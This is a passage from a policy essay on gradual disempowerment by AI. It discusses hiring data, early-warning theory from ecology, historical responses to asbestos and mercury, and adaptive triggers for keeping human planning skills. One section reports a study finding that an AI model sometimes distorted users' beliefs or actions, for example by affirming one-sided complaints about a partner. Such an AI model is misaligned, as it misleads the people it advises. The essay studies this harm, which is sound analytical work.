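Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, instead of comparing occupations. If AI is reducing the hiring of young people, adopters should cut it first. But firms choose whether to adopt, and a struggling firm might both buy AI and stop hiring to save money. Firms that haven't adopted AI might also stop hiring because they plan to adopt it next year, or cut jobs because they have lost customers to adopters. The comparison would then show little difference between the two groups, even though AI had reduced hiring in both.

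A large employer could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which offices get an AI system first. If those offices hired fewer trainees over the following year than the offices still waiting, AI would be the most likely reason. Researchers would also need to know who now does the trainees' former tasks, because an office where AI does them has replaced people, while one where senior staff do them may just be short of money. A record of how many days each team spends in the office would help test the remote-work explanation.

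Some official bodies already collect part of this information. Between February and April 2026, the Banque de France asked about 7,000 firms how they used AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 per cent of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and that 31 per cent of the firms using it had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The survey mostly measures use, but researchers can compare its results with the same firms' employment, as Bergeaud and colleagues did.

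In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that this and the other main official sources either lack details about workers, such as age and occupation, or have samples too small for precise results. For now, their payroll data fill that gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the payroll study, says they will update the main results every month. That is much faster than most official statistics, but it depends on a private company continuing to share its records.

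In March 2025 New York State began asking employers directly, on the form they must submit before large layoffs, whether automation or AI was a reason. No company said yes in the first months. The form would also miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because it records dismissals and the American gap comes from people whom firms never hired. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large companies and federal agencies report the jobs they decided not to fill because of AI, as well as those they cut. Companies would still be judging the cause themselves, and some would have reasons to exaggerate or deny AI's role.

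### What conversations with AI say about autonomy

Anthropic has data on how AI affects what individual users believe and do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations that risked distorting users' picture of reality, leading them to value judgements that were not their own, or getting them to act against their values. For example, someone might describe an argument with their partner and ask whether the partner is manipulative. If the AI says yes after hearing one side, the user may leave with a false belief about the relationship.

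Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though *Who’s in Charge?* reports much higher rates when people asked about relationships or how to live. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate as one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs about reality and one in 6,000 for distorted actions, or roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations in the sample. These rates are low, but people have an enormous number of conversations with AI, and the rate rose over the period studied.

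Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations favourably, but tended to rate them poorly when they seemed to have acted on the advice. A company or regulator that relied on customer satisfaction could therefore record an improvement while people's judgement got worse.

The study inferred the potential for harm from the conversations alone. It did not follow users afterwards to find out whether they had kept a false belief or regretted a decision. It would also miss a slower change, in which good advice leaves people less and less used to deciding for themselves. The rising rate, like the fall in youth hiring, has several possible explanations. For example, Claude may have become more likely to mislead people, or people may have begun to trust it with more personal questions.

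The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues describes other early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people accept its answers without enough scrutiny. It also reports that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less social contact. These findings concern individuals, as does the drop in Polish doctors' detection rates after their clinics introduced AI.

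Individual autonomy and collective influence can change independently. Someone who lets Claude write every message to their family may have given up some control over their own life, but their employer still needs their work and their government still needs their taxes. Someone else might use AI with excellent judgement and still lose all their bargaining power because their employer uses it too. The conversation data are most relevant to culture, where influence depends on people forming their own views.

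### Measuring influence over the state

The easiest figures to obtain about the state are again counts of use. American federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses, and the lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700 entries, over twice as many as a year earlier. But a program that sorts emails counts as one entry, the same as a program that helps decide who receives a benefit.

AI could matter a great deal in military command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an American programme to connect all the armed forces' sensors and commanders. The plan is for AI to collect and analyse information with increasing autonomy so that commanders can decide faster. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has recommended a framework for measuring the programme's progress. To judge human influence, one would also want to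 know, for example, how often commanders reject the system's recommendations and whether they have time to consider alternatives.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. The law would count as completely automated on a measure of AI's role in legislation, but the councillor had chosen the subject, and his colleagues could have voted against it. They might have read it more carefully, though, if they had known that ChatGPT had written it.

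Political scientists measure influence itself by comparing what citizens want with what the government does. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They found that once they took account of what rich people and organised interest groups wanted, the preferences of the average citizen had almost no effect on whether a change happened. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed about most of these policies, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Average citizens often got what they wanted, but researchers disagree about whether their preferences were the reason.

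Researchers could repeat such a study every few years in countries that automate their governments at different speeds. If policy followed public opinion less closely where officials had handed more decisions to AI, this would be much more direct evidence of disempowerment than any figure on jobs. The evidence would be slow to gather, because researchers need hundreds of decisions to see a pattern. The study could also fail if AI changed what people wanted, because a government whose AI systems had persuaded citizens to support its plans would appear to be following public opinion closely.

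## Would a warning come in time, and would anyone act on it?

An indicator can measure lost influence accurately and still be useless if the figures come too late or nobody with power responds to them. Ecologists have learned a lot about the timing of warnings by trying to predict when lakes and fisheries will collapse. The history of industrial poisons shows how people respond to them, because governments often had decades of notice.

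### How much time a warning must leave

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the point after which action no longer works. It starts only when researchers have enough data to be confident that something is wrong, and it must be long enough for a government to decide what to do and then do it.

Suppose councils across a country start replacing their planning officers with software. After 15 years, too few experienced officers will be left to train new ones. Researchers need five years of data to be sure that officers' skills are declining, so the lead time is 10 years. Parliament then takes four years to pass a law, and training enough officers takes another eight. The response takes two years longer than the country has, even though the warning came with two-thirds of the time remaining.

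| What changes | Lead time | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 12 years | Two years too late |
| Better data reveal the decline after three years | 12 years | 12 years | Just in time |
| Parliament has a bill ready and passes it in one year | 10 years | 9 years | One year to spare |
| Training courses stay open, so training takes five years | 10 years | 9 years | One year to spare |

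If AI improved faster and the 15 years shrank to 10, the country would need all three improvements. With them, researchers would give their warning after three years, leaving seven years for the law and the training, which would take six.

In reality nobody would know the 15-year figure in advance, so a government could not tell whether it had time to spare. Some scientists have therefore looked for generic warnings that might let people detect that a system is close to collapse even if they don't fully understand how it works.

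### Why some systems slow down before they collapse

Some systems change little until they reach a tipping point, where a small further push moves them abruptly into a different state. A lake can absorb fertiliser for decades and then turn green with algae within a few seasons. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains why such systems may show warning signs beforehand. Near many tipping points, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. Similarly, as a bowl becomes shallower, a ball inside it takes longer to roll back to the middle after each knock.

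A simple autoregressive model, in which each measurement depends partly on the one before, shows what this does to the data:

yₙ₊₁ = a × yₙ + σ × εₙ

Here yₙ is the system's distance from its normal level at measurement n, and a is the share of that distance that remains at the next measurement. The last term is a new random shock, in which σ sets the typical size and εₙ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. As the system slows down, a approaches 1. Two things then increase: the correlation between successive measurements, or autocorrelation, which equals a, and the variance, which measures how widely the system fluctuates:

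Variance = σ² ÷ (1 − a²)

The table shows the effect when σ is 1.

| Share that remains (a) | What is left of a disturbance of 10 after three measurements | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 50 |

The random shocks are the same size in every row. The variance grows because the system hasn't recovered from one shock when the next arrives. In a simulated fish population, Scheffer and colleagues increased the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, which brought the population closer to collapse. The autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, became almost six times as large.

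Researchers have found these signals in living systems too. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes laboratory experiments in which yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as they approached a tipping point. Carpenter et al. (2011) altered the food web of an entire lake and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

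### A simulated fishery with a fast and a slow remedy

A year's notice is plenty for some remedies and far too little for others. In 2009, Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock examined this difference with a computer model of a fishery. According to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, which reused the model, they developed it from a series of whole-lake experiments.

In the model, large fish eat small fish, but small fish also eat the young of the large fish. The lake can therefore settle into one of two states. If large fish are common, they keep the small fish scarce and their own young survive. If large fish become rare, the small fish multiply and eat the young, so the large fish stay rare.

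Anglers can push the lake towards the second state by catching too many of the large fish, and homeowners can do so by clearing the shoreline, which removes the fallen trees where young fish hide. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that when angling was the cause, a cut in fishing could still prevent a permanent change 10 years after the shift had begun, but when shoreline development was the cause, restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift. Devitt's *Study* (2009), a university news release, quotes Carpenter's explanation that trees take too long to grow.

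Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) reports that the indicators did not rise sharply until the shift was under way. A warning at the start of the shift would have left 10 years to reduce fishing but would have come 45 years too late to restore the shoreline. Better indicators might help. *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems* (2009) compared six in a model of a polluted lake and found that one, based on rapid fluctuations, gave the best advance warning. But a better indicator would have to give warning at least 45 years before the shift began for shoreline restoration to work in Biggs's model.

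The numbers apply only to that simulated lake, but the distinction between fast and slow remedies applies more widely. A government could wait for a warning before raising a tax on AI, but it would need to protect the supply of planning officers before any warning came. Some fast remedies also depend on slow ones, since a council can suspend its software at once only if it still has officers to do the work.

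### False alarms and collapses without warning

Even when there is enough time, the warning signals may be unreliable. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested them on data from a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. For each dataset, they fitted one model of a stable system and another of a system approaching a tipping point. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model to count how often a method detected an approaching tipping point and how often it raised a false alarm.

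They compared the usual search for rising variance with a method that directly estimates whether the system is moving towards a tipping point. The table shows the share of approaching collapses each method detected when they allowed false alarms in 5 per cent of stable systems.

| Data | Measurements | Caught by rising variance | Caught by the model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
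| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

A test is no better than chance if it catches 5 per cent of collapses and gives false alarms in 5 per cent of stable systems. Using rising variance to catch 90 per cent of collapses would have produced false alarms in 49 per cent of stable simulated populations, 81 per cent of stable water-flea records and 93 per cent of stable ice-core records. The test conditions were also favourable, because the artificial collapses all came from the kind of tipping point the methods assume.

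Suppose an inspectorate monitors 1,000 public offices, of which 100 are close to losing the ability to work without AI. If it used rising variance as its warning sign and matched that sign's best result in the table, it would identify 25 of the 100, miss 75 and raise false alarms about 45 healthy offices. Nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong. A minister who had sent trainers to several healthy offices might well ignore the next alarm.

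The signals may also be less reliable than earlier successes suggest. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) points out that researchers often test signals on historical cases chosen because a collapse occurred. To test the effect of this selection, the paper's simulations kept populations in constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching. In 266 cases the population died out anyway, by chance, and many of these showed rising variance or autocorrelation beforehand.

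A stable population dies out by chance only if it suffers several misfortunes in quick succession. Each measurement is then lower than the last, which looks like the warning signal of slow recovery. That signal did precede a collapse, but it could not have predicted one, because most populations at that point would have recovered. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the argument to large chance movements that don't end in collapse, and notes that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance.

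Other collapses give no warning because a large outside shock causes them, or because conditions change too quickly for a trend to appear. In some models, variance even falls before a population dies out. Sudden change is a serious possibility with AI. If a new model let most employers automate the same job within months, annual figures might show only one or two unusual values before the job disappeared.

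Field data have been discouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined 18 plankton communities, one plant and one animal in each of nine lakes. They classified only four as having passed the relevant kind of tipping point. Most indicators predicted change no better than chance, though those that combined data on several species did slightly better than those based on one.

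Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied honeybee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. Their mathematical models implied that a failing colony should slow down before it collapses. In simulations, all the indicators became statistically reliable with 10,000 days of data, but beekeepers rarely have records that long, which is more than 27 years. In real hives, the expected trends appeared but barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in the hive's average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still only modestly.

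Social statistics are often much sparser than hive temperatures. Suppose an indicator of human influence is published once a year, and its autocorrelation rises from 0.5 in one 20-year period to 0.7 in the next. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.25, which is larger than the 0.2 rise, so after 40 years analysts still could not be confident that anything had changed.

### Does gradual disempowerment have a tipping point?

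All of this assumes there is a tipping point to detect. The main reason to expect one is the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which companies use their profits from AI to buy influence that makes it easier to replace more people. If each round made the next easier, society might pass a point after which the process would continue even against most people's wishes. Arthur's model of competing technologies has such a point, reached when one technology leads the other by five sales.

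Disempowerment may be a steady drift, because thousands of organisations replace people at different times and for different reasons. Suppose people make 90 per cent of a country's important decisions, and their share falls by two percentage points a year. After 30 years it is 30 per cent. If the random fluctuations around this line stay the same throughout, their variance and autocorrelation do not rise. Analysts usually remove the long-term trend before they calculate these signals, which in this case would remove the only evidence of the decline.

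Finding the signals would not prove that a tipping point existed either. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings describe a model in which variance and autocorrelation increase for a time even though grazing reduces the population smoothly, without any tipping point.

Both descriptions could be right at different scales. A planning office may reach a tipping point when its last experienced officer leaves, because nobody is left to train a successor. If hundreds of offices pass that point in different years, the national figures will decline smoothly. Boettiger and colleagues warn of a similar problem in landscapes, where a change in one place can spread to its neighbours until the whole area has changed. Ecologists who study only the landscape as a whole can miss this spread, because the total may show no slowing down beforehand.

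This suggests that a government should look for critical slowing down, if at all, in individual offices. It could also measure recovery directly. Scheffer and colleagues note that scientists can disturb a system slightly and time its recovery, with little risk of pushing it past a tipping point. A council could switch off its planning software for one day a year and record how long staff took to clear the backlog. If they needed two days in 2027 and three weeks in 2032, the office would have become more dependent on the software, whether or not there was a tipping point ahead.

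The council would still have to decide how much dependence was too much. A tipping point is a definite place where the danger lies, even if nobody knows where it is, but with steady drift each year is only slightly worse than the last, and people have to choose a limit themselves.

### What governments did with warnings about asbestos and mercury

Environmental history has many cases of early, correct warnings. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected them in the two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013).

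The delay in regulating asbestos was among the longest. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen jagged particles like glass. Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931, and then only in parts of the industry. It banned the last type of asbestos in general use in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. The 2001 volume cites a Dutch estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims and saved €19 billion.

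The 2013 volume covers the mercury poisoning at Minamata, in Japan. In May 1956 Hajime Hosokawa, a doctor at a hospital run by the chemical company Chisso, reported patients with an unexplained disease of the nervous system. By 1959 university researchers had traced it to mercury in local fish. That October Hosokawa fed waste from Chisso's factory to a cat, which developed the same disease. The company kept the result secret and continued to release mercury until 1968, when it stopped using the process that produced it. The government officially accepted the cause a few months later, 12 years after Hosokawa's first report.

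In both cases, inspectors and doctors had found the harm, but people who profited from the product could hide evidence, dispute it or postpone action, so a better indicator would not have solved the main problem. Asbestos cancers also often appear decades after exposure, so each year's delay looked less dangerous than it was.

Governments sometimes respond much faster. The 2001 volume also describes TBT, a chemical used in paint to keep boat hulls clean. From about 1976, oysters in Arcachon Bay, on the French coast, repeatedly failed to reproduce. France restricted the paint on small boats in 1982. The oyster farmers knew what they had lost, had a common interest in getting it back, and could point to a product that boat owners could replace. Worldwide restrictions on larger ships took until 2008.

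Gradual disempowerment has few equivalents of the oyster farmers. People may not notice that their vote has come to matter less, as they would notice losing a job. They also adapt to losses in ways that give them less reason to reverse them. When a lake is often full of algae, swimmers and anglers go elsewhere, so fewer people stand to gain from cleaning it. Similarly, people who stop expecting their council to listen might arrange their lives to need less from it.

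### How many early warnings are false alarms?

Like Casper and colleagues, the agency's editors mostly chose hazards that turned out to be real, so their cases cannot show how often warnings are correct.

The 2013 volume addresses this in a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, which builds on a study they published with Martin Krayer von Krauss in 2007. They searched the literature on science policy, interviewed experts, and found 88 hazards to health or the environment that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked whether a government had regulated each hazard and whether later evidence showed that it was harmless.

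Only four cases passed both tests: the American government's response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against a fungal disease of maize. The researchers judged that the other 84 included real dangers, risks that were still uncertain, and cases where the authorities had never imposed any rules. They concluded that fear of false alarms was not a good argument against precaution.

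The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disputed this in 2007. He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the study had classified many uncertain risks as real on weak grounds. For example, it had treated some statistical associations as proven causes, and cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements. Cox argued that such generous criteria could have caused the researchers to miss false alarms.

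Their definition also leaves out alarms that never led to a rule, which can still use up money and public attention. The researchers started from warnings that somebody already considered mistaken, not from a list of all warnings, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false. The study is therefore only weak evidence that false alarms are rare, though it is good evidence that critics of precaution have exaggerated some of their examples.

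Gradual disempowerment would be hard to add to such a list, even in hindsight. If a country protects its planning officers and its citizens keep their influence, the protection may have worked, or the danger may never have existed. Organisations spent enormous sums before 2000 on repairing the millennium bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were needed.

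### When the people who must respond are losing capacity

Unlike asbestos, gradual disempowerment could weaken the statistical offices, auditors, journalists and legislators who would have to notice a warning and act on it. If officials delegate more of their analysis to AI and experts leave, as in Sahoo's scenario, governments will take longer to respond just as the evidence becomes stronger.

In the planning example, suppose the country has a bill ready and has kept its training courses open, so it needs one year for the law and five for the training. A warning in year 5 leaves 10 years for six years' work, a margin of four years. But ministers ask for three more years of data. As experienced officers retire, each year of waiting adds half a year to the training. By year 8, seven years are left but the law and the training would take seven and a half, so the three-year delay has used up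 the entire four-year margin.

This makes it dangerous to wait and see whether a trend continues, which is the usual way to reduce false alarms from unreliable indicators. While a government waits, it may lose the people it needs to respond. A warning already becomes less useful as AI becomes more entrenched, and it would lose its usefulness faster if the government's own competence were also declining.

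Kulveit and colleagues give two more reasons to expect slow responses. AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, and its complexity may make oversight harder. Ministers would also have an easy excuse to do nothing if output and household income were rising when the warning arrived.

AI could also make responses faster. A program that read every planning decision in the country could detect within weeks a change that an annual survey would miss for years, and it could help officials draft a law. These are gains if some people can still check the program's work.

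### How people game published indicators

When a measurement affects people's money or reputation, they have a reason to improve the figure instead of what it represents. This is the usual reading of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described a similar problem with monetary policy targets in 1975.

In the early 2000s, for example, the government told English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients waited in ambulances outside, because the four hours did not start until the hospital admitted them to the emergency department. The target reduced recorded waits, and many of the improvements were real, but no one could tell from the figures how much of the waiting had moved to the ambulances.

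A council could do the same with indicators of human influence. If inspectors expected officers to overrule at least 2 per cent of the software's drafts, managers could tell the officers to make trivial changes to two in every 100. The council would meet the standard, but the officers would have even less time to look for serious mistakes.

Governments can also interfere with the figures directly. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced senior staff at the national statistics institute after inflation had become embarrassing. For years afterwards, official inflation was often less than half of what private economists estimated, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country for its inaccurate data. Argentines could at least compare the official figures with prices in the shops, but they would have found it much harder to check an official index of their influence over the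 state.

Secrecy makes some kinds of gaming harder. Inspectors could visit offices without notice and plant different mistakes in the software's drafts each time, so nobody could prepare for a particular test. They could publish the results afterwards for outsiders to examine. But inspectors need a budget and permission to enter the offices, and a government that disliked their results could withdraw both.

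## Which early measures can be corrected if they prove wrong?

A government that acts early against gradual disempowerment will have incomplete knowledge and will make some mistakes. Collingridge expected mistakes with any new technology, and his remedy was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct, rather than to forecast better. Genus and Stirling observe that writers on responsible innovation often cite his dilemma without engaging closely with the rest of his argument.

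### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory, but they can make progress by finding out where it is wrong. Collingridge thought that, likewise, nobody can prove in advance that a decision is right. He therefore rejected methods that weigh outcomes by their probability, as the earlier calculations with p and e do. When a technology is new, people don't know everything that could happen, and he thought putting numbers on the possibilities would only hide their ignorance.

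Croy quotes Collingridge's definition of a corrigible decision. If the decision is wrong, people find out quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair the damage quickly and cheaply. A rule requiring planning officers to record their own decision before seeing the software's nearly meets this definition. After a year, inspectors could compare offices with and without the rule. If it made no difference, the councils would have lost some of their officers' time and could drop the rule the next day. If the councils instead abolished the officers' posts, a mistake might take years to show and more years to repair.

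Control cost is the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. When people cannot estimate it, Collingridge advised them to choose options with low fixed costs, so that they have less money to lose. He also advised them to stay flexible by keeping several technologies available, and to prefer technologies that are insensitive to error. With such a technology, people find and fix mistakes early enough to end up almost as well off as if they had chosen correctly.

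He acknowledged that all of this is expensive. Suppose a council can rent planning software for £100,000 a year if it signs a ten-year contract, or for £130,000 a year if it can leave at any time. Over ten years, the freedom to leave costs an extra £300,000. But if the council wants to stop after two years, it will pay £260,000 in total under the flexible contract and £1 million under the fixed one. The flexible contract is cheaper on average if the chance that the council will want to leave after two years is more than about 29 per cent.

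### Signs that a technology will be hard to change

Collingridge's four signs of an inflexible technology give mixed results for AI.

| Sign | Data centres | Workplace agents | AI in public administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long construction time | Yes, often years, including the wait for a power connection | No, a firm can start within days | Sometimes, because public purchasing is slow |
| Large units | Yes | No, a firm can buy access for one employee | Yes, when one system serves a whole country |
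| Heavy capital investment | Yes | Little for the user | Varies |
| Special infrastructure | Yes, including power lines and cooling | Links to the firm's files and accounts | Links to official records |

Data centres show all four signs, but they can do many kinds of work. If a country decided that AI should no longer judge planning applications, the same computers could run weather models. The investment is inflexible, but the owners could change how they use it if they found customers who paid enough.

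Workplace agents show almost none of the signs, but they are less safe than this suggests, because the signs describe the new technology and leave out what it replaced, such as staff the firm has since dismissed. A more useful test for gradual disempowerment is how long people would need to resume the work without AI. They might need a week to take back a firm's travel bookings and ten years to take back the work of a planning department.

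In public administration, the size of the unit that adopts a measure matters most. From 2016, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes from their annual tax records. The estimates were often wrong, and the government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million. If each local office had chosen its own method, some would have made mistakes, but one faulty formula would not have affected the whole country.

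### Objections to small, correctable steps

Croy's main objection is that nobody can tell how much to spend on keeping a decision correctable. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted. In 1908 carmakers could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because they neither foresaw the problem nor had the means to measure it. Similarly, the council choosing a software contract needs to know whether its chance of leaving is above or below 29 per cent, and Collingridge had given up on forecasts of that kind.

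Croy also doubts that some decisions keep more options open than others, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is practically infinite. Keeping the desirable options open is what matters, and people need some foresight to know which those are.

These objections have less force against measures for gradual disempowerment, because people already know they would want to keep the option of taking decisions back from AI. They can see why this option would be useful without knowing exactly what will go wrong. Croy himself accepts that people can justify correctable choices once they can predict some of the dangers.

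He proposes a weaker version of Collingridge's rule, that at least some of the options people develop should be easy to correct. When people know very little, they should try a variety of approaches and narrow the range as they learn. For example, a country with 300 councils could pay 30 of them to have officers decide every case, and let the rest choose how to use planning software. Those 30 would keep a supply of trained officers, and researchers could compare them with the rest.

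Collingridge wanted to avoid any decision that people couldn't take in small steps, but Genus and Stirling note that problems such as climate change seem to require large changes soon. They argue that small steps can add up to a radical change, but concede that this only partly resolves the tension. The difficulty is greater if AI spreads quickly. If the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI doubles every year, a parliament that revises its rules every two years will face a share four times as large at each revision as at the one before.

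Small steps can also lead people into gradual disempowerment. Suppose a council lets software decide applications for garden sheds. The change passes Collingridge's test because the council risks little, can check the results and can reverse the decision next month. House extensions come next and look just as safe. After 20 such steps, the council may have no officers left who can decide applications. Each step may be easy to correct when it is taken even if the whole series is not, so people need to judge how easily they could correct the series.

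Collingridge's method also depends on people being able to object. Genus and Stirling quote his view that learning by trial and error needs "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". He never explained how to decide which groups count as affected, or how to give influence to those without it. Gradual disempowerment would take away the vetoes his method relies on.

### Measures that wait for a trigger

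A government can prepare a large measure in advance and use it only if an indicator reaches a certain value. This partly answers the objection about urgency, because the government would not have to start from nothing. Water engineers have developed the idea furthest. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two existing methods for planning under deep uncertainty and named Collingridge as one of the idea's forerunners.

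Their method starts from what they call adaptation tipping points. A measure reaches its tipping point when it no longer achieves its objective, as when the sea rises too high for a sea wall. Unlike the tipping points of lakes and fisheries, these involve no sudden collapse. Planners estimate when a measure will reach its tipping point under many possible futures. A rough estimate is enough, such as "in about 50 years, but no earlier than 40 and no later than 60".

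Planners then draw the possible sequences of measures like lines on a metro map, with stations where they can change from one line to another. In one illustration, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners can choose among four actions. Two would work for the next 100 years in every scenario, a third would do so in all but one scenario, and the fourth would last only about five years before planners had to change again. A table beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route, so planners can see whether a cheap first step would leave them with only expensive options later.

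The plan also includes signposts, which planners monitor, and triggers, the values at which they must take further action. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They caution that following one plan cannot show that a planning method works, because there is no rival plan to compare it with.

### How the Thames plan has worked

London has used a plan of this kind since 2012. It covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments along the Thames Estuary, as well as the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that the Environment Agency closes against very high tides. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials monitor the estuary every five years and update the plan every ten.

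The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, Thames Barrier closures, and public and institutional attitudes to flood risk. Each closure interrupts shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency limits closures to an average of 50 a year. If closures are heading towards that limit, defence owners have to raise the walls upstream so that the agency can let higher tides through.

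By 2021 the number of closures had shown no statistically significant increase. It exceeded ten in only three years, including 2013–14, when the agency closed the barrier 50 times. Because the limit applies to the average, that one stormy winter did not trigger a building programme. Planners who relied on closures alone would have missed an earlier sign of change, the faster rise in sea level. At Southend, it rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990.

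The Environment Agency changed several dates after its first full review, as described in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Decision or action | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or improve the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
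| Time allowed to plan higher defences downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The barrier's 2070 deadline stayed the same, but the agency brought the choice forward by ten years to allow more time for planning and approval before construction. A government preparing for gradual disempowerment could also underestimate how long its response would take.

Because land along the estuary is in great demand, keeping the choice open until 2040 also means that the Environment Agency will need the right to land for every option. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven, including a new barrier further downstream and areas of marsh that would store flood water. But the required heights of the defences stay the same when the dates change, so a revised forecast would mean reconsidering when to build but not what to build.

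Gradual disempowerment would be harder to plan for than flooding in London. A tide gauge measures the flood threat directly, and few people dispute that London should be protected. AI might also weaken the public bodies that would have to respond, whereas a rising sea does not make the Environment Agency less competent.

### A trigger for planning offices

A trigger for human influence could use the test in which inspectors add known mistakes to the software's drafts. In this invented example, planning officers now catch 80 per cent of those mistakes, and if they caught fewer than 50 per cent, too few of them would be competent to train others. The prepared measure is a law that requires officers to decide one case in five without the software and gives councils money to hire the staff they need.

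The law would take a year to come into force. Councils would need another year to hire, and the officers three more to recover their skills, so the whole response takes five years. The test also has a margin of error. If inspectors plant 400 mistakes across the country, the result will usually be within about 5 percentage points of the true figure. To be safe, the government should assume that skills keep declining until the response has had its full effect:

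Trigger = lowest acceptable rate + (yearly decline × years needed to respond) + margin of error

If officers' results fall by 4 points a year, the trigger is 50 + (4 × 5) + 5, or 75 per cent. The results would reach it in 15 months.

| Yearly decline | Trigger | Time until officers reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 60% | 20 years |
| 2 points | 65% | 7.5 years |
| 4 points | 75% | 15 months |
| 5 points or more | 80% or higher | They have already reached it |

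Waiting for a trigger is therefore worthwhile only if the decline is slow. If officers lose 5 points a year or more, the government should act at once. A rate that high is plausible, since the Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 6 points within months, although that study measured something different. The government would not know the rate in advance, so it could follow the Environment Agency, which sets its deadlines by the highest official projection of sea-level rise.

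The law should also settle who decides. An auditor independent of ministers could run the test and publish the result. If the result reached the trigger, the measure could take effect a year later unless parliament voted to stop it. Starting in 1990, the United States used a similar procedure to close military bases. An independent commission drew up a list of bases, and if the president approved it, it took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Members could not remove their own district's base from the list, and Congress never rejected a list.

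The measure also needs a way to end. It could stop once officers have caught at least 80 per cent of the mistakes for three years in a row, or after a review finds that practising without the software makes no difference.

Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that regulators acting under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten, loosen or change their rules as they learn. He would give more of this authority to technically competent bodies, but he admits that this moves power away from elected ones and raises questions of accountability and legitimacy. That shift is particularly awkward here because the measure is meant to protect citizens' influence. This is a good reason to let the auditor measure the decline but leave the trigger, and the power to stop the measure, to parliament.

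### Four kinds of early measure

Early measures differ in their cost, how quickly a government can undo them, and which later options they preserve. The consequences of dropping a measure too soon matter just as much.

| Measure | Main cost | Time needed to undo it | What it keeps open | Result of dropping it too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
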